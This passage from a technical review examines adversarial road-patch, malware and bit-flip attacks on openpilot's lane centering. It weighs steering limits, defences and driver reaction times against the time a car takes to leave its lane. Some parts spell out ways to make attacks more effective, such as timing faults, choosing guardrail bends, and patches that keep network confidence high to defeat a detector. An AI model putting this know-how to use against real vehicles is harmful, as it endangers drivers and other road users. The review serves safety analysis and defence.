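### Would the 0.9 seconds survive the ISO limits?

On the local road, the ISO limits would make no difference. At 20 m/s, the modelled steering rate gives a jerk of 3.9 m/s³, below the standard's limit of 5 m/s³, and the car crosses the line just before its lateral acceleration reaches the 3 m/s² limit. An attack that used all the permitted steering could reach the line in 0.76 seconds.

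On the highway, capping lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² and jerk at 5 m/s³ throughout would delay the car slightly, raising the shortest possible time from 0.81 to 0.98 seconds. If the jerk limit applied only to a half-second average, as in UN Regulation No. 79, the shortest time would be 0.90 seconds.

Half of the 80 scenarios were on highways. If the recorded clips had the same speeds as the simulator runs, the ISO limits would have raised the average time for the car to leave its lane from about 0.89 seconds to between 0.93 and 0.97 seconds. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond would still be about a second and a half too late to keep the car in its lane.

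openpilot's own torque limit would have mattered more. The older Toyota rule of 1.5 seconds from zero to full torque, which applied in version 0.7.0, limits jerk to 2 m/s³ if full torque gives the RAV4 3 m/s². The car would then need at least 0.95 seconds to reach a local-road line and 1.30 seconds to reach a highway line, plus about a tenth of a second for the steering motor to respond. The average of those two minimums, 1.13 seconds, is longer than the average that Sato and colleagues found. Their simulated car could probably steer faster than the real RAV4 they took their recordings from.

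The attack is also harder to sustain on a car that steers more slowly. With this torque limit, a car at 29 m/s covers 38 m of road before it reaches the highway line, compared with 24 m under the modelled limit of 25° a second. Some patches that succeeded in simulation might therefore have been too short on the real RAV4. A longer patch would solve that problem, however, and the car would still reach the line in 1.30 seconds, only about half of the assumed reaction time. A strict steering limit makes the attack more laborious to set up, but on these figures it doesn't give a driver who reacts slowly enough time to recover.

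### Changing the steering request when confidence drops

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, a second group (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested road patches on openpilot in LGSVL at 20 m/s. They varied the position of the patch and the share of its surface that carried the pattern. The unprotected car strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m from its normal path, enough to leave a highway lane in every case.

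The only stated cap on the modified controller is a maximum steering angle of 50°. On a RAV4 at that speed, 50° at the steering wheel would correspond to a lateral acceleration of 7.8 m/s², so such a cap has no practical effect on an attack. The results include the greatest deviation but not the time taken to reach it, so they cannot show whether a driver could have responded.

Jiao and colleagues were mainly testing a defence. They noticed that the network's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply near a patch but stayed fairly steady in normal driving. Their system treated low confidence as a sign of attack. It then steered by whichever of the last seven images had given the highest confidence, allowed for more uncertainty in the lane lines' position, and braked.

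With the defence, the largest deviation fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 m. That keeps a centred car inside a highway lane, but 0.4 m is more than the 0.285 m available on a narrow local road. The seven stored images cover 0.35 seconds, which is most of the time an efficient attack needs, so reusing them could considerably limit the false steering. Braking also helps, because slowing from 20 to 15 m/s reduces the jerk at the same steering rate by 44 per cent.

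This defence works only if the attack lowers the network's confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could try to design a patch that bends the lane lines while keeping confidence high. A limit on steering doesn't have this weakness, although it lets the car drift much further.

### Newer driving models

Two later tests connected openpilot to a simulator and let its steering affect the next image. Neither gives the simulated car's steering limits, so their results, unlike those from 2021, cannot be converted into times to lane departure.

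*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* used openpilot 0.9.7, which was released after comma.ai had stopped relying on lane lines. The experimenters altered the network's target curvature directly, rather than placing a patch in the image, while the car drove over a marked stretch of road at 50 mph. They equate the change to at most 10° of steering, which on a RAV4 would produce a lateral acceleration of about 1.9 m/s², well inside the ISO maximum. Without any safeguard, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in all 120 runs.

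The experimenters also copied the panda's safety checks into the simulation, although the limits they report are for acceleration and braking, not steering. With a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds, adding the checks lowered the share of accidents prevented from 48.3 to 45.8 per cent. The difference is three runs out of 120 and is probably not meaningful. It is unsurprising that the checks didn't help, since they block only commands that exceed a limit.

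Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested openpilot without an attacker. They built scenes with road damage, tyre marks, shadows and reflections in the CARLA driving simulator and drove a simulated Audi through them with a speed limit of 45 mph. Tyre marks led the car into a wall. In the road-damage scene, 92 per cent of the images met the failure criterion, a deviation of more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds.

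A constant lateral acceleration of only 0.09 m/s², about 3 per cent of the ISO maximum, is enough to meet that criterion. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to LMDrive, a research system that combines images with language, and recorded failures in 78 per cent of cases with misleading marks and in 11 per cent even without them. Their openpilot figure is good evidence that ordinary marks can misdirect the car, but weaker evidence that the car leaves the lane before a driver can respond.

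A check that uses information from outside the camera can keep the car in its lane during an attack, not just slow the attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches against research self-driving systems in the CARLA simulator. On two of them, TCP and NEAT, patches designed to cause wrong steering misled the neural network, but the car stayed in its lane. Both systems follow a route of GPS points and discard the network's steering when it points too far from the next point. The car stayed in its lane even when the experimenters replaced the network's output with a constant left turn.

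With that rule switched off, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still resisted the patch, probably because of how its controller converted the planned path into steering, but it left the lane when the experimenters forced a constant turn. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

These results come from two places in one town, and the simulator supplies route points that match the road. An ordinary lane-keeping car may have no planned route, and its satellite position can be wrong by more than the distance to the lane line. The experiment still supports adding a second source of lane position, because a rule that uses it can reject a turn the road does not require, even when the turn is gentle enough to stay within every steering limit.

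An attack is also easier to sustain if the attacker can change the picture while the car is moving. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle, changing the displayed pattern according to how the victim responds. In simulation, this diverted the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The diverted systems included TCP, whose positioning rule had defeated the fixed patches.

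Sun and colleagues designed the attack to keep the victim driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules, so it never needs a sharp swerve. Limits on steering rate or lateral acceleration would therefore have little effect on it. Their scenario involves a passenger who may not know the route, whereas a driver using lane keeping would at least have to notice the car taking a wrong turn.

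## Fault injection with commands held inside the limits

A road patch does not always make a car steer as hard as its limits allow, so patch tests only partly measure what those limits permit. Fault injection measures this more fully because the experimenter can replace a value inside the running software with a wrong one as large as the limits allow, without changing the camera image.

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested this kind of fault injection on openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator. Malware planted in the car reads the messages that pass between openpilot's programs, works out the car's speed and its distance from the lane lines, and rewrites the steering, throttle and brake commands on their way to the car. An attacker who only paints markings on a road can't rewrite commands this way.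 The results still matter for misdirection attacks, because the altered commands were small enough for openpilot's safety rules to accept, and a deceived camera could lead openpilot to send similar ones.

### Steering towards the guardrail and away from it

The simulated car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) round a left-hand bend, in a lane near the right guardrail, and approached a slower vehicle. When the car came within 0.1 m of one edge of its lane, the malware steered it towards that edge. Zhou and colleagues ran each attack 240 times with a steering limit of 0.5°, which they give as openpilot's maximum, and 240 times with a stricter limit of 0.25°.

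| Direction and limit | Runs with an alert | Runs with a hazard | Runs with a collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 0.5° | 50.8% | 187 | 175 | 1.11 s |
| Left, 0.25° | 0.4% | 90 | 1 | 1.33 s |
| Right, 0.5° | 0.8% | 240 | 240 | 1.63 s |
| Right, 0.25° | 0% | 240 | 240 | 1.39 s |

At the stricter limit, steering right caused a crash in every run, and the simulated driver prevented none of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, openpilot is designed so that a wrong steering command should take at least a second to move the car significantly off its path. An average of 1.39 seconds meets that requirement.

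The cars in the attack runs probably left their lanes before this average of 1.39 seconds, and perhaps well before. If the steering turned by 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, as in the patch simulations by Sato and colleagues, a car with the RAV4's geometry would cover the last 0.1 m to the line in about half a second. Zhou and colleagues define the hazard as driving out of the lane but do not say how far out. Their simulated car crossed lane lines 0.46 times a second on average even without an attack, and they recorded no hazards in those runs, so touching a line evidently did not count as one.

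### What halving the limit changed

Leftward collisions fell from 175 to 1 when the limit was halved, the best result for a tighter limit in any of the simulations. A car steering left had more road to cross before it hit anything. It was also steering in the direction of the bend, so some of the steering only kept it in its lane. For an attack of fixed duration, half the steering gives roughly half the sideways movement, which may be too little to reach an obstacle on the far side of the road.

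The tighter limit did much less to keep the car in its lane than to prevent collisions. Leftward hazards fell by about half, from 187 to 90, and in those 90 cases the car still left the lane after 1.33 seconds on average. The definition of a recoverable attack depends on the lane line, not on a collision, so the smaller improvement is the relevant one.

Rightward collisions stayed at 240. The guardrail was close, and the road curved left, away from a car that steered right. Under any cap on steering, a car at 60 mph that stopped turning on a bend of 950 m radius would still drift 0.73 m outwards in 1.39 seconds, which is about the whole margin in a highway lane.

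The bend may matter even more than this, because the meaning of 0.25° is unclear. Zhou and colleagues' equations apply the limit to the change in steering, but their list of attacks sets the steering angle itself to the limit. If the malware held the steering wheel at 0.25°, the car would steer almost straight ahead, and a RAV4 at that speed would have a lateral acceleration of only 0.07 m/s². The rightward crashes would then come almost entirely from the car's failure to follow the bend, and halving the angle would make no difference. If 0.25° is the change per step, the steering could turn at 25° a second, and the attack would be strong enough to push the car out of its lane.

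Neither reading explains why the rightward hazard came sooner at the stricter limit. At half the steering rate, a car takes about 26 per cent longer to move a given distance, so the time should have risen from 1.63 seconds to about 2.05. Instead it fell to 1.39 seconds, and the spread between runs was only about 0.1 seconds, far too small for chance to explain the difference. Something else must have changed between the two sets of runs. The malware used fixed values at 0.5° but chose its values during the drive at 0.25°, which could have altered when or where the attacks began. The leftward times rose by 20 per cent, which fits the expected slowdown, but their averages include only the runs that ended in a hazard.

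The comparison therefore supports the claim that a tighter limit can keep a car from reaching a distant obstacle. It doesn't show how large the benefit would be on an ordinary road, because Zhou and colleagues tested only one bend from one lane and changed other things besides the limit.

Speed also affected the outcome. When the malware braked while steering, collisions fell to 17 of 240 runs at the looser limits and to none at the stricter ones. When it accelerated while steering, all 240 runs under each set of limits ended in a collision, though some of those cars may have hit the vehicle ahead. The braking result fits the formula for lateral acceleration.

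### A simulated driver who does not watch the lane

The simulated driver responds to an alert from openpilot, to braking, acceleration or steering beyond the limit, and to a speed more than 10 per cent above the cruising speed. The response begins 2.5 seconds later. Braking then builds up according to

brake = e^(10t − 12) / (1 + e^(10t − 12)),

where t is the time in seconds and 1 means full braking. The formula gives 12 per cent of full braking at 1.0 second, 50 per cent at 1.2 seconds and 95 per cent at 1.5 seconds. Zhou and colleagues apply the same reaction to sudden steering, and the malware stops as soon as the driver acts.

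None of these triggers depends on the car's position in the lane, so the driver will do nothing even if the car crosses the line and heads for the guardrail, as long as each command stays inside the limit and openpilot raises no alert. At the stricter limits, openpilot raised an alert in only 4 of 1,440 runs across all six types of attack.

At the looser limits, the simulated driver prevented 83.3 per cent of the hazards that the acceleration attacks would have caused. At the stricter limits, the hazards took 5.03 seconds on average to develop, twice the assumed reaction time, yet the driver prevented only one because the others did not trigger a reaction. The driver model makes this outcome almost certain, although Zhou and colleagues conclude from it that their attack is good at escaping a driver's notice. A real driver would feel the car speed up or see the guardrail approach.

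For steering, the driver prevented no hazards because of the 2.5-second reaction time. Half of the leftward runs at 0.5° raised an alert, but the average hazard came more than a second before the driver could act. The study assumed this reaction time rather than measuring it in people, and drivers who respond within a second might have done better.

The panda was not running either, because openpilot's commands to a car in CARLA bypass the panda's hardware and software. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote the limits into the malware. They tested how commands of a permitted size affect a car, but not whether the panda would pass them. Their simulation also omits the way many real cars reduce torque when the driver pushes against the wheel. Since the changes that began with *openpilot 0.9.9*, neither 0.25° nor 0.5° corresponds to a single current setting.

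### How much the timing helped the attacker

The malware's attacks could be timed, unlike those using a patch on the road. Zhou and colleagues also ran attacks under the looser limits that started at a random time and lasted 2.5 seconds. Across the six attack types, 53.5 per cent of these caused a hazard. Under the same limits, attacks that started at a dangerous moment and continued for as long as it lasted caused a hazard in 76.6 per cent of runs.

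Duration mattered more. When the malware started at a dangerous moment but stopped after a random time between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, the rate dropped to 26.9 per cent. A patch attack must also persist. Its designer can partly compensate for having no control over timing by choosing the location, and a bend with a guardrail on the outside would be an obvious choice.

### Curvature faults with the panda's checks copied

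Chen, Xiao and colleagues came closer to reproducing a patch attack in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, the study that altered openpilot 0.9.7's target curvature directly. They used MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator that does not include the panda's checks, so they copied those checks in software. In their "mixed" attacks, they also falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead. The table gives the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something.

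| Safeguards switched on | Curvature attacks | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and copied checks | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| AEB that uses the falsified data | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, copied checks and AEB with its own sensor | 53.33% | 51.67% |

The copied checks may not have limited steering at all, since Chen and colleagues state ranges only for acceleration (2 m/s²) and braking (3.5 m/s²). *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, describes a "virtual Panda" that copies the panda's exact logic, and it also gives figures only for acceleration and braking. That study didn't need steering limits, so if Chen and colleagues reused its code, they may never have added any.

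A steering check would probably not have changed the result for curvature attacks. A rate limit of 25° a second could have delayed the swerve by up to 0.4 seconds, but a maximum lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² would have allowed the full 10° fault. The cruise-control study found the same for a limit that was certainly present. With emergency braking off and the driver and the checks on, all 1,000 attacks succeeded without triggering either safeguard.

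Under the mixed attacks, adding the checks reduced the share of accidents prevented from 69.17 to 38.33 per cent, a difference of 37 runs out of 120. The extra accidents were all lane departures or side collisions, which rose from 22.5 to 54.17 per cent of runs. One possible cause is that the checks discarded openpilot's own hard braking, which left the car travelling faster and so moving further sideways for the same curvature. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the drop in prevention. They do report that the driver alone did better than the driver together with emergency braking, because emergency braking had the highest priority in their simulation and overrode the driver's steering correction.

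### Braking in the reaction-time results

Chen and colleagues gave their simulated driver a better reason to act than Zhou and colleagues did. It steers back to the centre after a lane departure warning, or when the predicted distance to a lane line falls below 0.5 m. But in four of the six traffic scenarios, openpilot came within 0.5 m of a lane line without any attack, and in one it came within 0.07 m. Some simulated drivers may therefore have started to respond before the car reached the patch.

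The prediction is also more reliable here than in a real attack. The experimenters changed the target curvature but not the detected lane lines. A real patch could falsify those lines too, which would distort the distance used to trigger the warning.

Braking accounts for many of the prevented accidents. Every scenario had a vehicle ahead. The attacked car accelerated towards it, and emergency braking stopped the car before it left its lane. This happened in about 40 per cent of the curvature runs with no driver involved. The driver also brakes for a collision warning or an unsafe following distance, so the 48.33 per cent prevented by the driver includes accidents prevented by braking. On an empty road, nothing would trigger this braking.

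The share of curvature accidents prevented fell from 77.5 per cent with a driver reaction time of 1.0 second to 55.83 per cent at 1.5 seconds and 40 per cent at 3.5 seconds, which was no better than emergency braking alone. If braking would have saved the same 40 per cent of runs in every case, the driver saved about 62 per cent of the remaining runs at 1.0 second, 26 per cent at 1.5 seconds, 14 per cent at 2.5 seconds and none at 3.5 seconds. This estimate is rough, because different runs may have ended safely each time. It still fits the arithmetic of lane margins better than the published rates do, because it implies that a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can rarely prevent an accident.

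Even with a reaction time of 1.0 second, drivers prevented more accidents than should be possible against a full-strength attack. At a constant 1.9 m/s², a centred car in a highway lane comes within 0.5 m of the line after 0.5 seconds and crosses it after 0.88. A driver who notices at 0.5 seconds and needs another second to react would always act too late. Chen and colleagues count driving out of the lane as an accident, so the cars in the prevented cases must have stayed in their lane. Either the faults often produced much less than the maximum, or the drivers started to respond early.

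The 58.11 per cent reported for a reaction time of 2.0 seconds does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 120, so that set of runs may be incomplete.

### Slippery roads

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with less grip between tyres and road, this time with the driver, the copied checks and emergency braking that used the falsified data as safeguards. Against curvature attacks, these safeguards prevented 47.27 per cent of accidents at normal grip, 44.17 per cent with grip reduced by a quarter and 45.83 per cent with grip reduced by half. With grip reduced by three quarters, as on ice, the rate fell to 18.33 per cent.

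Reduced sideways grip is a more likely explanation than longer braking distances, which are unlikely to be the main cause because prevention of accidents from false distance readings fell much less, from 50.83 to 43.33 per cent. If dry tyres can provide about 9 m/s² of lateral acceleration, a quarter of that grip provides about 2.2 m/s², less than the 3 m/s² that ISO 11270 permits. A tyre that is already braking hard has even less grip left for steering.

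Steering limits give the driver an advantage on a dry road, where lane keeping may use 3 m/s² and the driver can correct with much more. On ice, tyre grip caps the attack and the correction at the same low value. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) notes that tyres often saturate before the steering reaches its own limits. Once they do, more steering no longer produces proportionally more sideways force, and the usual linear equations for a car's motion stop being valid. This makes an attack harder to detect and recover from. A limit based on those equations would also miscalculate the car's sideways motion.

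### Faults inside the neural network

Later experiments injected faults at an earlier stage, in the neural network that interprets the camera image. A cosmic ray or low voltage can flip bits in memory, changing one of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. openpilot's controller then works from a false path, much as it does in a misdirection attack.

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, flipped two bits at a time in the 50 weights that mattered most to the network's accuracy. openpilot crossed a lane line in 62.5 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent without faults, but only 0.3 per cent ended in a collision with a roadside object or a vehicle in the next lane. The researchers attribute the low collision rate to openpilot's safety checks, which returned control to the driver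 in 18.3 per cent of runs. Those checks help when a fault makes openpilot behave strangely enough to trigger an alert, but alerts almost disappeared when Zhou and colleagues kept their commands inside the limits.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for pairs of bit flips that bent openpilot's predicted path as far as possible to one side. They activated the flips when the car was already near that edge of its lane. They tested openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA at an initial speed of 35 mph (56 km/h).

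Faults that steered right took the car out of its lane in every run, after 1.32 seconds on average, and 87.5 per cent of runs ended in a side collision. Faults that steered left took the car out of its lane in 85 per cent of runs, after 2.17 seconds on average. Collisions came after about 2.9 seconds on average in both directions. A driver who responded 2.5 seconds after the fault began would have been too late to keep the car in its lane but might have had a few tenths of a second to soften or avoid the crash.

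Part of that speed came from the timing of the fault. Across all the fault types that Zhao and colleagues tested, including unwanted acceleration, the average time to a hazard was 3.64 seconds when they waited for a dangerous situation before activating the fault and 6.50 seconds when they activated it at random. They describe no simulated driver and no panda checks, so the experiment shows how much time there is to respond but not what share of attacks a driver could stop.

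Zhao and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network. The car left its lane in half of the 40 runs and had no side collisions. The researchers had selected these bit flips to cause acceleration, so the absence of side collisions is not evidence that newer versions resist steering faults better.

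## How quickly drivers correct a steering error

Attack studies, including those by Sato and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, usually give the driver 2.5 seconds to react. That figure comes from a handbook for truck drivers and is for braking when there is a hazard on the road ahead. In experiments where the car was made to steer wrongly, drivers reacted faster, mostly within 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, but they were paying attention.

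### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

In *WIP*, a short workshop paper from February 2021 on the same road-patch attack, Sato, Shen and colleagues divide the 2.5 seconds into 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 seconds to act. They cite the California Department of Motor Vehicles' commercial driver handbook. Its section on stopping distance gives an average of 1¾ seconds for an alert driver to recognise a hazard after seeing it, and another ¾ to 1 second for the average driver to hit the brakes. The total is 2.5 to 2.75 seconds, and Sato and colleagues use the lower end.

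The DMV cites no experiment for these values. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Controlling Speed* gives the same 1¾ seconds in nearly the same words, so the two states probably share a common text. A California Highway Patrol manual gives 0.75 seconds to perceive and 0.75 seconds to react, or 1.5 seconds in total, which is one second less than the California DMV's total for the average driver. In the earlier formula, replacing 2.5 seconds with 1.5 raises the strongest recoverable attack on a highway from 0.22 to 0.55 m/s².

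The DMV wants truck drivers to leave enough room to stop, so overestimating their reaction time does little harm. In an attack study, the same overestimate makes the attack look harder to recover from than it is.

The handbook's driver also has a different task, which is to spot a distant hazard, decide that it is dangerous and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. In a misdirection attack the car itself moves, and a driver holding the wheel can feel it turn and resist at once. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulator study that also reviews earlier research, reports that steering reactions come 0.1 to 0.2 seconds sooner than braking reactions. It gives a range of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering reactions to an urgent surprise during manual driving.

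Drivers react more slowly when the car is steering itself. The same review describes an experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane on a straight road. Drivers who were steering themselves reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and those using partial automation after 1.27 seconds. A second task, unrelated to driving, delayed reactions by as much as 0.3 seconds. The standard deviation with automation was 0.61 seconds, so times near 2 seconds were probably not rare. The 2.5-second figure is therefore too long for a typical attentive driver but may suit a slow or distracted one.

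### Whether drivers would take over on seeing the patch

A driver who recognised the patch as a hazard could take over before the car reached it, in which case no steering limit would matter. To test whether drivers would do this, Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked participants to imagine that lane centering was steering the car, then showed them still images of the view from the driver's seat 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would leave its lane. At 1 second, the patch was just about to take effect. For each image, participants said whether they would take over.

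Sato and colleagues tested three versions of the malicious patch, from faint to densely marked with white, and a plain patch for comparison. Even with the most visible version, fewer than 25 per cent of participants would have taken over before the patch took effect. At 2.5 and 3 seconds, when a driver with the handbook's reaction time could still have prevented the lane departure, the share was below 20 per cent for that version and below 15 per cent for the two fainter ones, about the same as for the plain patch. Participants who wanted to take over were apparently wary of any patch on the road and had not recognised the pattern as a threat.

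An online survey measures what people think they would do, and nobody in this one was driving or at risk. It may overstate drivers' caution, because a question about each image directs attention to the road surface, which a driver on a familiar commute may hardly look at. It may also understate their caution, because someone with children in the back seat may be more careful than someone answering questions for money.

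The sample also leaned towards people who trust lane centering. Participants were 32 on average, and 79 per cent had used at least one such system. Sato and colleagues accepted only participants who chose not to take over on the unaltered road. This filtered out random answers but also excluded nervous drivers. All the images came from one local road. On a highway the car covers more ground in the same time, so the patch is further away and harder to see at each of these moments. The survey left out the version of the attack with several separate patches, which might look stranger.

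Most importantly, the last image came before the car had moved. The survey roughly estimates how many drivers would act early, but the other three quarters could still respond to the swerve.

### Reactions after the car starts to drift

Two experiments resemble that situation. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested people on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, for BMW. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* used a driving simulator in Ingolstadt, Germany, built from a Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform.

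| | Highway, Phoenix | Simulator, Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 18 | 31 |
| Speed | about 65–70 mph (105–113 km/h) | set to 100 km/h, slower in bends |
| Steering error | drift towards the right shoulder | too little steering in a bend of 190 m radius |
| Hands | off the wheel | off the wheel for 29 drivers |
| First steering by the driver | 0.42–1.44 s after the drift began | about 0.8 s after a tyre touched the centre line, on average |
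| Greatest deviation | one wheel over the line, for several drivers | into the oncoming lane, for every driver |

In Phoenix, a trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals and a hidden switch that made the car drift. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent warning and then one without. The unwarned drift is closer to a misdirection attack, which may trigger no warning. Drivers steered significantly sooner when they were warned. Because the unwarned drift always came second, drivers already knew that the car could fail, and someone who met an unwarned drift for the first time might react even more slowly.

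Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such errors. With 18 drivers, however, even a perfect record is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. The safety driver also waited until the participant was watching the road, and a camera-based system warned anyone who looked away for a few seconds.

The drift was probably much gentler than the legal maximum of 3 m/s². Witt and colleagues do not state its lateral acceleration, but at the maximum, a driver who took 1.44 seconds to respond would have drifted 3.1 m sideways before starting to steer. That is most of a lane's width, whereas the real cars put at most a wheel over the line.

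The Ingolstadt experimenters reproduced a failure they had seen in Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems on a country road. After almost 9 km of faultless automatic steering, the simulated car entered a bend slightly too fast to follow it within its lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s². At 90 km/h, for example, the bend would require 3.3 m/s². The car ran wide, towards an oncoming vehicle. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the centre line, too late to prompt any driver to react.

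Drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds after the front tyre touched the line to start moving their hands, and another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin steering. They reached their maximum steering angle 0.65 seconds later. On average, the cars spent 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane and travelled 40 m there. The oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line, so a typical driver got back with less than a second to spare.

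These reactions were quick, but no driver kept the car in its lane. The experimenters measured reaction times from when the car reached the line, because participants said that was when they realised something was wrong. The times therefore exclude the drift before that point. Drivers also felt no warning through the steering wheel, because the fault was that it turned too little. A patch that hides a bend would cause the same error, again with no warning through the wheel.

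The participants were 24 to 46 years old. The experimenters excluded drivers aged 55 and over, who react more slowly, so the general population would probably have done worse.

By the earlier formula, a driver who responds in 0.6 seconds with hands on the wheel can recover from a constant lateral acceleration of 2.3 m/s² on a highway. Reaching for the wheel adds 0.44 seconds, which lowers that limit to about 1.0 m/s². UN Regulation No. 79 allows a driver to let go for 15 seconds before the first warning, and most of the Ingolstadt drivers had their hands on or between their knees.

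The measurements also weaken an argument in the workshop paper. Sato and colleagues reason that even an alert driver would have only 0.25 seconds to notice, because the patch takes effect one second before the car leaves its lane and alertness doesn't shorten the 0.75 seconds of physical reaction. But 0.75 seconds is the time to hit a brake pedal. Drivers moved their hands from their knees to the wheel in 0.44 seconds, and a driver already holding the wheel needs less time.

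The time a driver has to respond depends on how the attack builds up. The jerk estimated earlier for the two simulator scenarios was 5.0 m/s³ on the highway and 1.3 m/s³ on the local road. A driver who steers back at 3 m/s² would need to respond within about 0.8 seconds on the highway and 1.0 second on the local road. Both times fall within the range measured in Phoenix, so some attentive drivers would have kept the car in its lane, but slower ones would not.

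### How engineers turn controllability into limits

Carmakers faced this problem long before anyone attacked a camera, because a steering motor can fail. *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (2006) describes a fault as a deviation of the front wheels from their intended angle. Engineers can measure the size and duration of the deviation, but they also have to find out how much of it a driver can control. The limit can't be zero, because a steering controller works by correcting small deviations and so always has some.

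The standard method comes from ISO 26262, which covers functional safety (protection against faults in a car's electronics). Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries, for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and for controllability. The controllability classes run from C0, "controllable in general", to C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable". The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. For a potentially fatal hazard that arises in everyday driving, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

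In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a generic system. They rated too little steering at level B and too much steering at level D when the driver was engaged. They assumed no torque limit in either the lane-centering software or the steering unit. A carmaker that can show that drivers cope with the strongest steering a limit permits would have grounds for a better controllability rating.

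For a driver who is not engaged, both hazards rate level D. Becker and colleagues treated disengaged drivers as a separate case because of reports that people misuse such systems. They cite one study in which disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration warned them of a lane departure, but cars still strayed up to about a metre over the line. Other research suggests that about 10 seconds can pass before a driver's attention returns to the road.

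Becker and colleagues propose limiting the lane-centering computer's control authority so that it does not interfere significantly with a driver taking over. They also propose that the torque be no greater than the current use requires. The maker must check that drivers have adequate time to resume steering if the system fails, including when it fails without notice. Becker and colleagues give no values in newton metres or seconds for these requirements, and leave the maker to determine them.

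Under one proposal, if the computer calculates a steering correction above its limit, it should switch to a safe state and notify the driver. openpilot instead reduces the request to the limit and keeps steering. The stricter rule could end an attack whose false bend requires more than the limit, as the patch on the scale-model road did, but a gentler false bend would not trigger it. The rule would also switch off the automatic steering in a real bend that is too tight, just when the driver needs it.

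The limiter can also fail. Becker and colleagues listed seven ways the torque limit calculation could go wrong, all of which could lead to a hazard.

Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, did the same for the steering motor. They rated steering that nobody asked for at level D. Too much assistance in response to the driver's own steering rated level C, because the driver has started the manoeuvre and keeps some control over it. From these ratings they derived two kinds of limit:

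- *Torque:* the motor's output must stay within a tolerance band, narrow enough that the permitted deviation is not itself dangerous.
- *Time:* after a fault, the system must reach a safe state within the "fault tolerant time interval". Makers should set this from empirical data or, if they have none, make it as short as the technology allows.

Becker and colleagues mention that some manufacturers consider 100 milliseconds for switching off the assistance, and a 300-millisecond timer for checking that the control program is running properly. Such short times matter because the car keeps drifting sideways after the fault ends. A fault that produces 3 m/s² for 100 milliseconds moves the car 1.5 cm and leaves it drifting at 0.3 m/s. If the wheels then straighten at once, the driver has another 2.4 seconds before the car reaches a highway line. After 300 milliseconds, the car has moved 13.5 cm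 and is drifting at 0.9 m/s, which leaves only 0.7 seconds.

The steering supplier JTEKT uses the time from failure to lane departure in its ISO 26262 analysis. In its scenario, the steering fails in an expressway bend, the forces on the tyres straighten the wheels, and the car drives straight out of its lane, as it would if a patch hid the bend.

A misdirection attack, however, bypasses the time limit. The steering unit carries out a valid command correctly, so it detects no fault and never starts the countdown. Only the torque limit still applies. Engineers treat harm from systems that work as designed separately from harm caused by faults, as a matter of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the Phoenix experiment belongs to that field. New guidance on steering faults does not necessarily cover lane keeping. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*,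 published in 2026, deals with minimum controllability in manual driving and excludes automated steering and hands-free misuse.

### Noticing, overpowering and steering back

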